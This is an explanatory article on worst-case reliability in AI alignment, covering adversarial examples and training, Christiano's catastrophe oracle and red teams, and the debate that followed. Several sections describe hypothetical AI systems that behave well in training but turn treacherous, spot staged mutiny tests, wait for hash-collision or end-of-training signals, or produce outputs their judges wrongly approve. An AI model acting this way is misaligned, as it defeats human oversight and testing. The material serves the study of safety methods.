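# Training reliable AI systems: worst-case performance as a part of AI alignment

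## What worst-case reliability means

Worst-case performance is how a system behaves on the worst input it could receive, as opposed to its average performance over many inputs. Engineers usually train a model by scoring its outputs on many examples and adjusting it until the average score is good. A model with an excellent average can still do something disastrous on an input that is very rare or unlike anything in its training. Between 2016 and 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that preventing such disasters is a central part of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Researchers have since tried to find inputs that cause such failures and train on them, compare many models with one another, prove that no such inputs exist, and examine a model's internal computations for signs of trouble.

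### Averages and worst cases

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is. The training distribution is the range of inputs on which engineers train the model, together with how often each input occurs. Engineers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly samples a small batch of inputs from this distribution, computes the loss on each, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by how often each input occurs, is low.

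An input affects training on average loss only as often as it appears. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and a model fails completely on one input in ten million. Those failures add 0.0000001 to the average loss. In a run of a million examples, there is about a 90% chance that no such input appears, in which case nothing in training pushes the model to handle these inputs well. A larger penalty does not help, because the loss on an input that never appears does not change any parameters. Inputs outside the training distribution never appear in training, so the model's output on them depends on how it happens to extend what it learned from other inputs. The extension is often sensible, but a low average loss gives no assurance of that.

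It helps to keep three quantities apart. A catastrophe, here and throughout, is a failure so bad that it must not happen even once.

| Quantity | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average loss, with each input weighted by its frequency | The training distribution |
| Probability of catastrophe in use | Chance that an input in real use leads to a catastrophe | The inputs that users and the world supply |
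| Loss on the worst input | Largest loss on any input in a stated set | The set alone; frequencies drop out |

If no input in a set leads to a catastrophe, then the probability of catastrophe is zero for any mixture of inputs from that set. A worst-case guarantee is attractive because it still holds when some inputs become more or less frequent. A low average loss gives much weaker protection. If every catastrophe adds at least 1,000 units of loss and the true expected loss is 0.01, catastrophes can occur on at most one input in 100,000. But engineers can only estimate the expected loss from a sample, and if the sample contains no catastrophes, the estimate leaves out the loss they would cause.

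To define a worst case, one must also specify the set of allowed inputs. In *Minimizing worst case error*, Cook (2020) imagines a programmer who approximates the sine function by a polynomial, accurate to within 10⁻⁸ everywhere between 0 and 2π. If people can also enter any number larger than 2π, the same program has an infinite worst-case error, because the polynomial grows without limit while the sine stays between −1 and 1. This is easy to fix for a sine function, but for a language model that accepts any text, it is hard even to describe the set of inputs on which one would want a guarantee. Choosing a narrow set doesn't by itself ensure reliability, since an image classifier that is right about almost every photograph can fail when someone alters the photograph imperceptibly.

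Christiano asked that no input lead to a catastrophe, not that a system do well on every input, which no system does. A system can meet this standard by declining a task, asking for help or giving a useless answer, which leaves designers room for a wide safety margin. "Worst case" here means the worst input. Alignment researchers also use the term more loosely, for any assumption that things will go as badly as possible, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people conflate several distinct reasons for making that assumption.

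### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 inputs, drawn independently from the same distribution as users' inputs, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance is about 5% at p = 0.0003 and smaller at any higher rate. So the developer can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

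Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, traces the rule to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The standard formula for a confidence interval doesn't work here because, with no events, it gives zero for both the estimated rate and the margin of error.

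If the public then uses the system 100 million times, the expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate incidents at scale from test results. At a rate of 0.0003, the result is 30,000 failures. The 10,000 clean tests do not rule out that many, though the true rate may well be zero. To bring the bound down to one expected failure, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

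Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) records no failures in 100,000 evaluations for gpt-oss-20b on four task templates and for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on five, with each answer decided by a majority vote of eight. This is too few evaluations to establish five nines on those templates, which by the rule of three would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

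Comparing two systems is no easier. Suppose an old system fails once in a million uses, and the developer hopes that a new one fails half as often. Ten thousand tests without a failure are only about 1.005 times as probable if the new system meets that hope as if it is no better than the old one, so they provide almost no evidence of improvement. A single failure in those 10,000 tests would be about twice as probable if the new system is no better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the general result that, as the failure rate falls, the evidence from failure-free tests approaches zero, while the evidence from one failure stays equally strong. (A red team is a group that searches for inputs on which a system fails.)

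The rule of three also requires that someone notice the failures and that the number of tests not depend on the results. AI testing often breaks these conditions. Medical trials can also miss side effects, so when a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In practice, AI developers look at the results as they go and keep testing until they feel satisfied. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a procedure that bounds the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid whenever the developer chooses to stop.

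For catastrophes, the most important condition is that use resembles testing. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the two if the developer knows what it is. If the difference is unknown, the bound no longer holds, because 10,000 tests without a failure on one kind of input don't limit the failure rate on another kind. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists ways this can happen even after developers have searched for bad inputs and trained on them. Users may encounter inputs that the developers never tried, or search for bad inputs with more resources than the developers had. An intelligent system may also avoid acting catastrophically while it suspects that it is in training. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the subject, explains that even a failure with a probability below one in a billion matters, because a shift in the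 distribution can raise that probability a great deal.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether worst-case reliability matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Film recommendations come close to this. A bad one wastes someone's evening, and the operators can correct the system before such mistakes add up to serious harm.

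In a low-stakes setting, differences between past and future inputs mostly stop mattering. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, then improves after the operators retrain it on the new cases. Christiano also states the goal formally. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions before the operators can train on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total outcome should fall short of an aligned system's by at most the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time; after a million decisions it is of the order of ρk/1,000. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this sort for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them rather than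 a proof.

In a high-stakes setting, where one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, so the formula's bound does not rule out losing all of it. Developers could not then retrain the system, because the disaster would be irreversible.

Daniel Ziegler, then head of the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, used this breakdown to explain alignment in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He credited it to Christiano. One half of the difficulty is oversight, because people want powerful AI systems to do things that people cannot do themselves and often cannot evaluate. Filan gave the example of a robot chief executive. A company that wants to reward it for decisions that serve long-run profit may be unable to tell which decisions those are.

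The other half is high stakes, which would remain a problem even if someone solved oversight completely. Judging each action perfectly might require many human experts or many runs of an AI system, which would be too expensive to do for every action in use. The trained system therefore has to get things right by itself, every time or very nearly. Ziegler described two ways in which a system that behaves perfectly in training could still fail afterwards. It could wait for a clear sign that training is over before it misbehaves, or it could fail at random, at a rate too low to show up in training but high enough to matter in use. If it failed once per million uses, 10,000 tests would have a 1% chance of catching a failure, while 100 million uses would produce about a hundred failures.

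An AI system can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, these small changes can still add up to a very bad outcome. Better worst-case performance would do little to help, because the problem is oversight.

### Malign and benign failures

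Christiano narrowed the problem further by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it does not know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or it may end up serving an attacker, as a computer with a security hole can. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal.

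"Benign" describes the mechanism of a failure, not its severity. A confused system in charge of something dangerous can kill people, as a confused human can. Christiano called such failures benign because they do not systematically work against human values, and he thought eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures do work against human values, and in his view they threaten human survival even without any other dangerous technology. He also thought they were less likely, and perhaps avoidable on every input. Much of his optimism about worst-case guarantees depends on limiting those guarantees to malign failures.

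Published failure rates rarely follow Christiano's distinction. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, the study of repeated use above, collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and counted failures in three increasingly broad ways: harmful answers only, then also answers that failed to refuse, then also gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers. Gibberish is about as benign as a failure can be, and even a harmful answer that a user coaxes out of a model would usually be benign in his sense, because the user is the one with the bad goal.

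Christiano conceded that the line between the two is not always sharp, and gave an example. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. Suppose also that the prediction is slightly wrong, say because it gives no weight to something the person cares about but seldom mentions. The error hardly matters when the system chooses among a handful of ordinary plans, but a search over every plan will favour those that sacrifice the neglected thing for even a small gain in the things the prediction does count. An ordinary prediction error then results in a capable system working against the person. Christiano hoped to keep the categories apart by aiming for corrigible behaviour, in which a system lets people correct it and helps them stay in control, instead of behaviour that is optimal by some estimate of their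 preferences. He described this hope as highly speculative.

### Two senses of "reliability"

In everyday speech, a reliable assistant rarely makes mistakes. Christiano doesn't include this kind of reliability in alignment. On his definition, often called intent alignment, an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If it buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator actually prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Teaching it more about fruit would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

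Reliability can also mean never failing malignly, which does belong to alignment as Christiano defines it. If a system pursues some other goal on one input in a billion, then on that input it is not trying to do what its operator wants. The failure does not come from ignorance, and more knowledge might make it worse. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected to this division between alignment and competence. He argued that it treats some urgent problems, such as defending people's values against manipulation by other AI systems, as matters of competence and so makes them look less important than they are.

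Training a system never to fail malignly requires an overseer, a person or process that judges whether the system's behaviour is acceptable and can recognise a malign failure. Christiano's concrete target was a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. An unaided human may be a poor overseer for a system that knows more than any human. His proposed remedy, amplification, builds a stronger overseer by letting a person work with many copies of an AI system, for example by giving each copy part of the question and combining the answers. He thought every method for improving worst-case performance was much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model being trained, and he attributed part of the field's pessimism about reliability to people imagining a model smarter than its overseer.

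## 2013 to 2016: Adversarial examples and learning without a single catastrophe

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that image classifiers with excellent average accuracy could fail on inputs almost identical to ones they got right. The researchers took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. They succeeded on every network they studied and every image they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

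Let x be an image, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let l be a wrong label. The aim is to find the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r the label l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the label l, adjusting the weight until the network gave the changed image that label. Unlike training, this search changes the image and keeps the network's parameters fixed.

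Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes of the same size chosen to cause errors. The experiments included a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 by the same measure made the network misclassify all of them. A developer who had tested this network only with random noise would have thought it robust.

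Adversarial examples built for one network could also fool others. Examples built for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, and a fair number also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. So an attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the network under attack.

Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling around an image would seldom hit. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that these examples fill broad regions, and that they arise because networks behave too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If someone changes each of n inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total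 rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if every weight has size 0.1 and every pixel changes by 0.1, the total rises by 7.84. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by only about 0.28, which is 28 times less. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image.

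The linear account led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little compute. It computes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Because the attack took little compute, Goodfellow and his co-authors could generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training and give them equal weight with the ordinary images. This is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly find inputs on which a system fails and train on them. (Szegedy and colleagues had already tried it with their slower attack, but saw an improvement only when they also disturbed the outputs of the network's internal layers.) The error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on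 images with random perturbations of the same strength hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks also helped little, with an error rate of 91.1% on examples designed against all twelve. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Training against the worst allowed change

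Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that adversarial training came to use:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as changing each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to one image, and E is the average of these losses over images from the training distribution. Training adjusts θ to make that average small.

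One round of training on MNIST went as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the allowed range, which was 0.3 per pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has moved more than 0.3 from its original value, bring it back to the limit. Do this 40 times.
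4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the parameters, and adjust the parameters to reduce that loss.

Step 3 approximately solves the inner problem, and step 4 makes progress on the outer one. It isn't obvious that step 4 should work, because changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst alteration can still be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks of this kind are not smooth everywhere and step 3 finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, though, the adversarial loss fell steadily.

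The resulting MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. Under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried, with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, it classified 89.3% correctly. Results were much weaker on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR10 network was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images and 45.8% accurate under attack, while the same kind of network without adversarial training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Robustness also required larger networks. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label.

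The accuracies measured under attack are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, because a stronger search might find changes that this one missed. To see how likely that was, the researchers restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Ruling those out requires a proof that covers every allowed change, which verification aims to provide.

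Even a perfect solution would guarantee robustness only to the allowed changes. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once an attacker could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3. The objective still averages over images, so rare ones barely affect it.

This work also relied on knowing the correct label for every adversarial example without having to judge each one, since a tiny change to a picture of a 3 leaves it a picture of a 3. Most of AI safety lacks this convenience. If an adversary can invent an entirely new situation for a system that takes actions in the world, someone has to judge whether its behavior was acceptable.

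### Learning with catastrophes

In May 2016, Christiano proposed a model of learning that includes such a judge. An agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts, goes through a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, which records everything the agent observed and did. In the simplest case, such as classifying an image, an episode has one input and one output.

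The judge is an oracle that can say whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a simple system, it might be a quality-assurance analyst reading the transcript. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if two conditions hold:

- the agent made a catastrophically bad decision;
- its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them.

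Christiano's example of a catastrophe was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

During training, developers can consult the oracle as often as they like, even about situations that have never happened, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. In use, the agent must act without the oracle, because there is no time for an analyst to review each action. If a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm has failed, regardless of how much reward it earned before. Its performance is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if there is none. Christiano also described a version with a separate training phase, in which catastrophes carry no penalty until training ends.

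The model assumes that at least one policy, or rule for choosing actions, never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. The agent aims to earn as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. It does not have to match a policy that earns more by taking a small risk of catastrophe.

Christiano's assumption that a safe policy exists replaces a much stronger statistical assumption, that future inputs will resemble past ones. The oracle lets developers create an input that would turn up once in a billion real episodes and have someone judge the agent's response to it, but they still have to think of the input.

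In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues sought a similarly strict guarantee. Their paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed research on systems that would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. One approach was for a system to notice when its training data left the right answer open, and to ask a person. The paper retold the parable of a network that the US army had supposedly trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A system of the kind they wanted would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and would ask about one. This approach relies on the system to detect its own uncertainty while in use, whereas Christiano proposed finding the dangerous cases beforehand and training on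 them.

### From exhaustive search to a game

With unlimited access to the oracle, learning without catastrophes is simple in principle. Christiano described a way to "harden" any learning algorithm by repeating two steps before each episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and look for a catastrophic transcript.
2. If there is one, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and return to the first step.

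The real episode begins only when the search finds nothing. Since the search covers every environment, the agent is then certain to complete the episode without a catastrophe.

The process ends because a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections. Christiano bounds this number by the time the learner takes to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The number can be small. Suppose the agent answers yes or no to each input, and the developers have a million candidate rules, at least one of which never answers catastrophically. The agent gives whichever answer most of the remaining rules give. Whenever that answer is catastrophic, at least half of the remaining rules gave that answer, and the developers can discard them. After at most 19 catastrophes, only one rule remains.

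Finding those 19 inputs takes the most computation. If an environment presents the agent with a series of n yes-or-no observations, there are 2ⁿ possible series. For n = 300, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can carry out the first step except on toy problems.

Christiano's practical substitute was a game between the agent and an adversary, both of which learn. They take turns, with the adversary choosing what the agent observes, in place of the environment, and the agent choosing how to act. The adversary wins if the oracle judges the resulting transcript catastrophic. A catastrophic transcript is added to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with a reward of +1. A safe transcript is added only to the adversary's data, with a reward of −1. The agent proceeds to a real episode once the adversary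 has failed in a set number of consecutive games, chosen by the developers.

This has the same structure as the objective for image classifiers. The adversary approximates the inner maximum, and training the agent reduces the loss that the adversary finds. But Christiano's adversary controls everything the agent observes, instead of only making small changes to an existing image. Having so many more options makes its search much harder. A long run of safe games is reassuring only if the adversary is good at the game, since a poor adversary would lose just as often to a dangerous agent.

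### Red teams and staged mutinies

Christiano discussed the adversary at more length in a second essay that month, on red teams. A red team has to be better at finding inputs that would cause a catastrophe than the real world is at producing them, though it does not have to find every one. If a team that good cannot make the agent fail, the agent probably won't fail in the real world either. He proposed testing the idea first in the video game Pac-Man, where developers can run as many episodes as they like and catastrophes do no harm.

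Being better than nature is a demanding standard. Christiano illustrated the difficulty in 2018 by supposing that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A red team that searched for twelve days would find about 20 failures. If using the system amounted to a search a thousand times as long, it would turn up about ten more. Christiano thought the real world would always be many times more complex than any training procedure, so some such failures were inevitable unless something made the adversary's job easier. He had already written in 2016 that the method had serious problems and could not work by itself, though it might work alongside others.

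The red team's most ambitious use would be against what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. An AI system with its own goals might cooperate while it is too weak to resist its operators, then turn on them when it expects to win. Its good behaviour under testing would be no evidence about what it would do later. Christiano proposed that the red team stage opportunities for mutiny, in which everything the system observes suggests that it could seize control and that nobody could stop it. If it tries, the oracle marks the transcript as catastrophic, and the system trains on the result.

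Staging chances to mutiny works well if the system can't distinguish them from real ones. Any policy that would seize a real chance would also seize a staged one, so training would find and correct it. But training penalises only the mutinies that the red team provokes, so a system that can spot the staging and mutinies only when the chance is real never receives a penalty. The red team therefore has to imitate every sign that a system might use to recognise a real chance.

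### Inputs that no adversary can construct

Some signs may be impossible to imitate, because some things are much easier to check than to make. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. A collision is a pair of different texts that produce the same string. Anyone can check a claimed collision by running the function twice. For a well-designed function with a 256-bit output, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a trillion attempts per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

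Suppose an agent behaves perfectly unless it observes a hash collision, in which case it does something catastrophic. This rule is simple and takes little compute to run. No red team can trigger the catastrophe, because none can produce a collision, so the adversary loses every game and the agent passes. Playing more games or using an adversary several times as clever would not help.

An input that a red team can't construct may still occur later, though perhaps not if constructing it would require breaking a perfect hash function. Red teams have limited computing power and time, and someone else may later be able to compute what they can't. Some problems are also easy for one person and practically impossible for everyone else. For example, someone who multiplies two very large prime numbers knows the factors of the result, but an outsider has no practical way to find them. A system that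 checks for proof that its training has ended could wait for a signal of this kind.

Christiano proposed blurring the agent's observations or making them more abstract. Blurring removes fine detail. A well-designed hash changes completely if a single character of the text changes, so an agent that sees only blurred versions of two texts cannot verify a collision or make its behaviour depend on one. Abstraction replaces raw data with a description, such as the statement that two texts have the same hash, which the red team can write without finding the texts. Both remedies narrow the gap between what the agent can recognise and what the red team can fabricate. They also remove information that the agent may need for its work, such as the exact code that a programming assistant has to read.

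A third possibility is to examine the agent's rule directly. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a system that would kill all humans if it received a solution to a certain logical formula. Perhaps no one can find a solution, but a person who can read the rule can still object to it. So relaxed adversarial training, the subject of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, lets the adversary describe a bad input without constructing it.

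### What the oracle has to judge

The scheme depends on the verdicts of the oracle, which is an overseer. For powerful systems, Christiano again wanted the overseer to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. The team would also need a way to find out what that system knew about its own actions.

Using AI systems to help with the judging creates another weak point. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is the system's training signal. The oracle in Christiano's model is such a helper. Adversarial examples against the oracle would be transcripts that it wrongly approves, and an agent trained on its verdicts has an incentive to produce them.

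In an online discussion in January 2019, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policy is always safe. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any catastrophic outcome, some environment will produce it whatever the agent does. For example, if someone has secretly cut a car's brakes, the car may hit a pedestrian however well the agent drives. No policy would then be safe, and hardening would never end. Shah concluded that the model needs either a limit on what the environment can do or an oracle that takes the agent's actions into account. He expected that the second kind of oracle would end up judging whether the agent could have known that its actions would cause something bad.

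Another participant replied that Christiano had already covered this. His oracle receives actions as well as observations, and it labels a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision given plausible observations. Shah answered that he knew this and was asking what the oracle would have to do in practice. If it does not count disasters that the agent could not have foreseen, then training prevents only foreseeable catastrophes, which is less than Christiano's description suggested.

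The other participant then pointed out a drawback of the stricter goal. An agent that must never let any catastrophe happen would spend much of its effort predicting and preparing for disasters, leaving less for its actual task. The agent needs some slack, so the oracle has to decide when the agent is to blame, such as whether the driver of the car is at fault for not testing the brakes before setting out. Christiano's essay gave no rule for such cases. Shah did not think it had to, but he thought it should have said that the oracle needs to be able to make these judgments.

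Shah's objection is right about what the model guarantees, but it matters less for the use Christiano had in mind. A system that deliberately turns its abilities against its operators can foresee the harm, so an oracle that does not flag honest accidents can still flag this behavior. The hard cases mostly involve negligence, which is closer to benign failure than to malign failure.

Shah also doubted that developers needed to train against catastrophes at all, because even a fairly weak agent, if it was corrigible, would probably know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour. Wei Dai replied, and Shah agreed, that developers might need this training to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Without it, an agent could seem corrigible on every input in training and then do something malign in use.

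## 2017: The argument that reliability is a central part of alignment

In February 2017, Christiano set out what he thought alignment research had to achieve. He divided the work into reliability, reward learning, and deliberation with amplification.

Reliability concerns the gap between average and worst-case performance. Reward learning concerns the objective. Training pushes a system towards whatever its developers score, so the score has to be close to what people want. Amplification concerns tasks that people can't score well, such as city planning, which was Christiano's example. Developers could use people's ratings to train a system to draw up plans that sound good to people. Training a planner with better judgment than any person would require better ratings, and the obvious way to get them is to spend billions of dollars building the plans and seeing which ones work.

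Christiano thought that known approaches to reward learning were much closer to working than known approaches to reliability. Researchers recognised the reliability problem and understood it fairly well, but most of them worked on improving performance instead. His list of methods for improving reliability included adversarial training and agreement among many models, and he revised it a year later.

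### Why a perfect reward signal is not enough

Suppose a company uses ten years of records to train a system to run an electricity grid, and a perfect judge scores every decision the system makes in training. In those records, two major power lines never failed during the same heat wave. Two controllers could make identical decisions on all of the records and both get perfect scores. If both lines then failed in a heat wave, the first controller would cut power to a few districts, while the second would keep supplying everyone until the whole grid collapsed. The judge would condemn the second controller's decision, but this situation never came up in training, so nothing in training favours the safer controller.

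A more accurate judge can't help here, because the scores are already correct. The controller can't consult the judge during use either, because it has to act within seconds. A malign controller that behaved well only while its operators could shut it down would also get a perfect score.

In an online discussion in 2018, Christiano explained how amplification might bridge the gap. The overseer, a team of earlier AI systems working together, would search for an input on which the new system behaves malignly. It would need to do this well only on average. If it fails in 10% of its attempts, 10% of the tests are wasted, but this doesn't mean that the new system fails on 10% of inputs. If the failures are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in 100,000.

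Another participant doubted that good average performance was enough, because an overseer could do very well on average across all the systems it might have to test and still fail on the one developers built. Christiano answered that developers would make tests of the current system about half of the overseer's work, so failing on that system would ruin its average. The participant pointed out that the mathematical bounds Christiano had in mind limit only the total number of errors, and could allow a thousand wrong answers in a row. Christiano replied that developers could run 1,001 tests, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. All of this assumes that finding a bad input is not too hard for the overseer. Christiano agreed that reliability research had to make the task easy enough, and that his approach would fail otherwise.

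### Three reasons to worry about unreliable systems

Christiano gave three reasons why unreliability was bad news. One was that deploying AI systems changes the world in ways developers can't simulate during training. A trading program may learn from decades of share prices, but once it manages enough money, its own orders move the prices. A treacherous turn is an extreme case, because a system gets a real chance to seize control only after people give it power. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* compares safe testing to driving a car on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might work 99.99% of the time there but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain.

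If mistakes do little harm, developers can keep retraining on whatever a changing world produces, as Christiano himself argued about low-stakes settings, so change alone doesn't create a need for worst-case guarantees. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* argues that, however slowly AI improves, a safe test environment will still differ greatly from a world with millions of fast, highly capable systems that can coordinate with one another. Gradual progress would surely make each generation a more realistic test for the next, but at some point systems would have their first opportunity to take control irreversibly, and no earlier generation could have shown what they would do with it.

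Christiano's next reason was that AI systems are connected and exposed to the same world, so a change that makes one fail may make many fail at once. Suppose a thousand systems each fail on 1% of days, so that an average of ten fail per day. If they fail independently, the number is usually close to ten, and more than 30 fail on fewer than one day in a million. If they are identical copies that all receive the same input, all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred.

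There is evidence that even systems trained separately share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had found that some adversarial examples made for one image classifier fooled others. More recently, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a strategy for beating KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, also worked against two other leading Go programs. The overlap is often only partial, though, so the evidence suggests that widespread failure is a risk rather than a certainty.

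The remaining reason was that a widespread failure could be catastrophic if the systems are extremely powerful or if society depends on them. The damage would depend on what people let the systems control. One reader of *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* suggested a switch, isolated from all networks, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers understand switches far better than AI systems, so they could make it very reliable. The switch would limit the damage from a failure that people notice in time, but it would help less if the system conceals what it is doing or if hospitals and power stations can't run without it.

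The argument depends most on this last premise. Without it, people could repair and learn from even frequent, simultaneous failures. Testing may miss a failure that people can't repair, since the world changes, and backup systems may not contain it because they share weaknesses with the systems they back up.

### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano wanted solutions that were secure, competitive and scalable, and he expected most research programmes to fall short.

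A secure method works even in the least convenient conditions, as if an adversary had chosen them. For example, a method isn't secure if it depends on the trained system not looking for signs that its training has ended, even if the system probably won't. Its designers would have to show that the method works even when the system does look for such signs. Establishing security requires argument and analysis as well as experiments, because experiments cover only the cases that somebody tried. The guarantee Christiano had in mind covered only malign failures, and only while people kept physical control of the hardware and the training process.

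He argued for such a strict standard partly because it guards against excessive optimism. When the future is uncertain, researchers can easily decide that a method will probably work and turn out to be wrong. If they must explain why the method works in the least convenient case, they can't fill gaps in the argument with optimism.

A competitive method produces systems about as efficient and capable as the best anyone could build by any means. It is easy to build something safe if it doesn't have to be useful, such as a spreadsheet, which was Christiano's example. He wanted the extra cost of alignment to grow more slowly than the system's total cost, so that its share falls towards zero. If a system costing 1 million units needs 1,000 units of alignment work, and one costing 10 billion needs 100,000, the share falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. If safe systems are much less efficient, whoever accepts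 the greatest risk of catastrophe will tend to build the most efficient systems. Preventing that would take domestic regulation and international agreements, which are harder to secure when safety costs more.

Making AI systems more reliable has so far meant accepting lower performance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, the leading method in 2022 for provably robust image classification, classified 84% of ordinary images correctly. Networks without such protection had reached that accuracy four years earlier. Reliability is also costly in conventional software. In a comment on *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an engineer who had worked on large cloud systems wrote that beyond about three nines (99.9% reliability), the cost of each further nine rises even faster than the reliability it adds.

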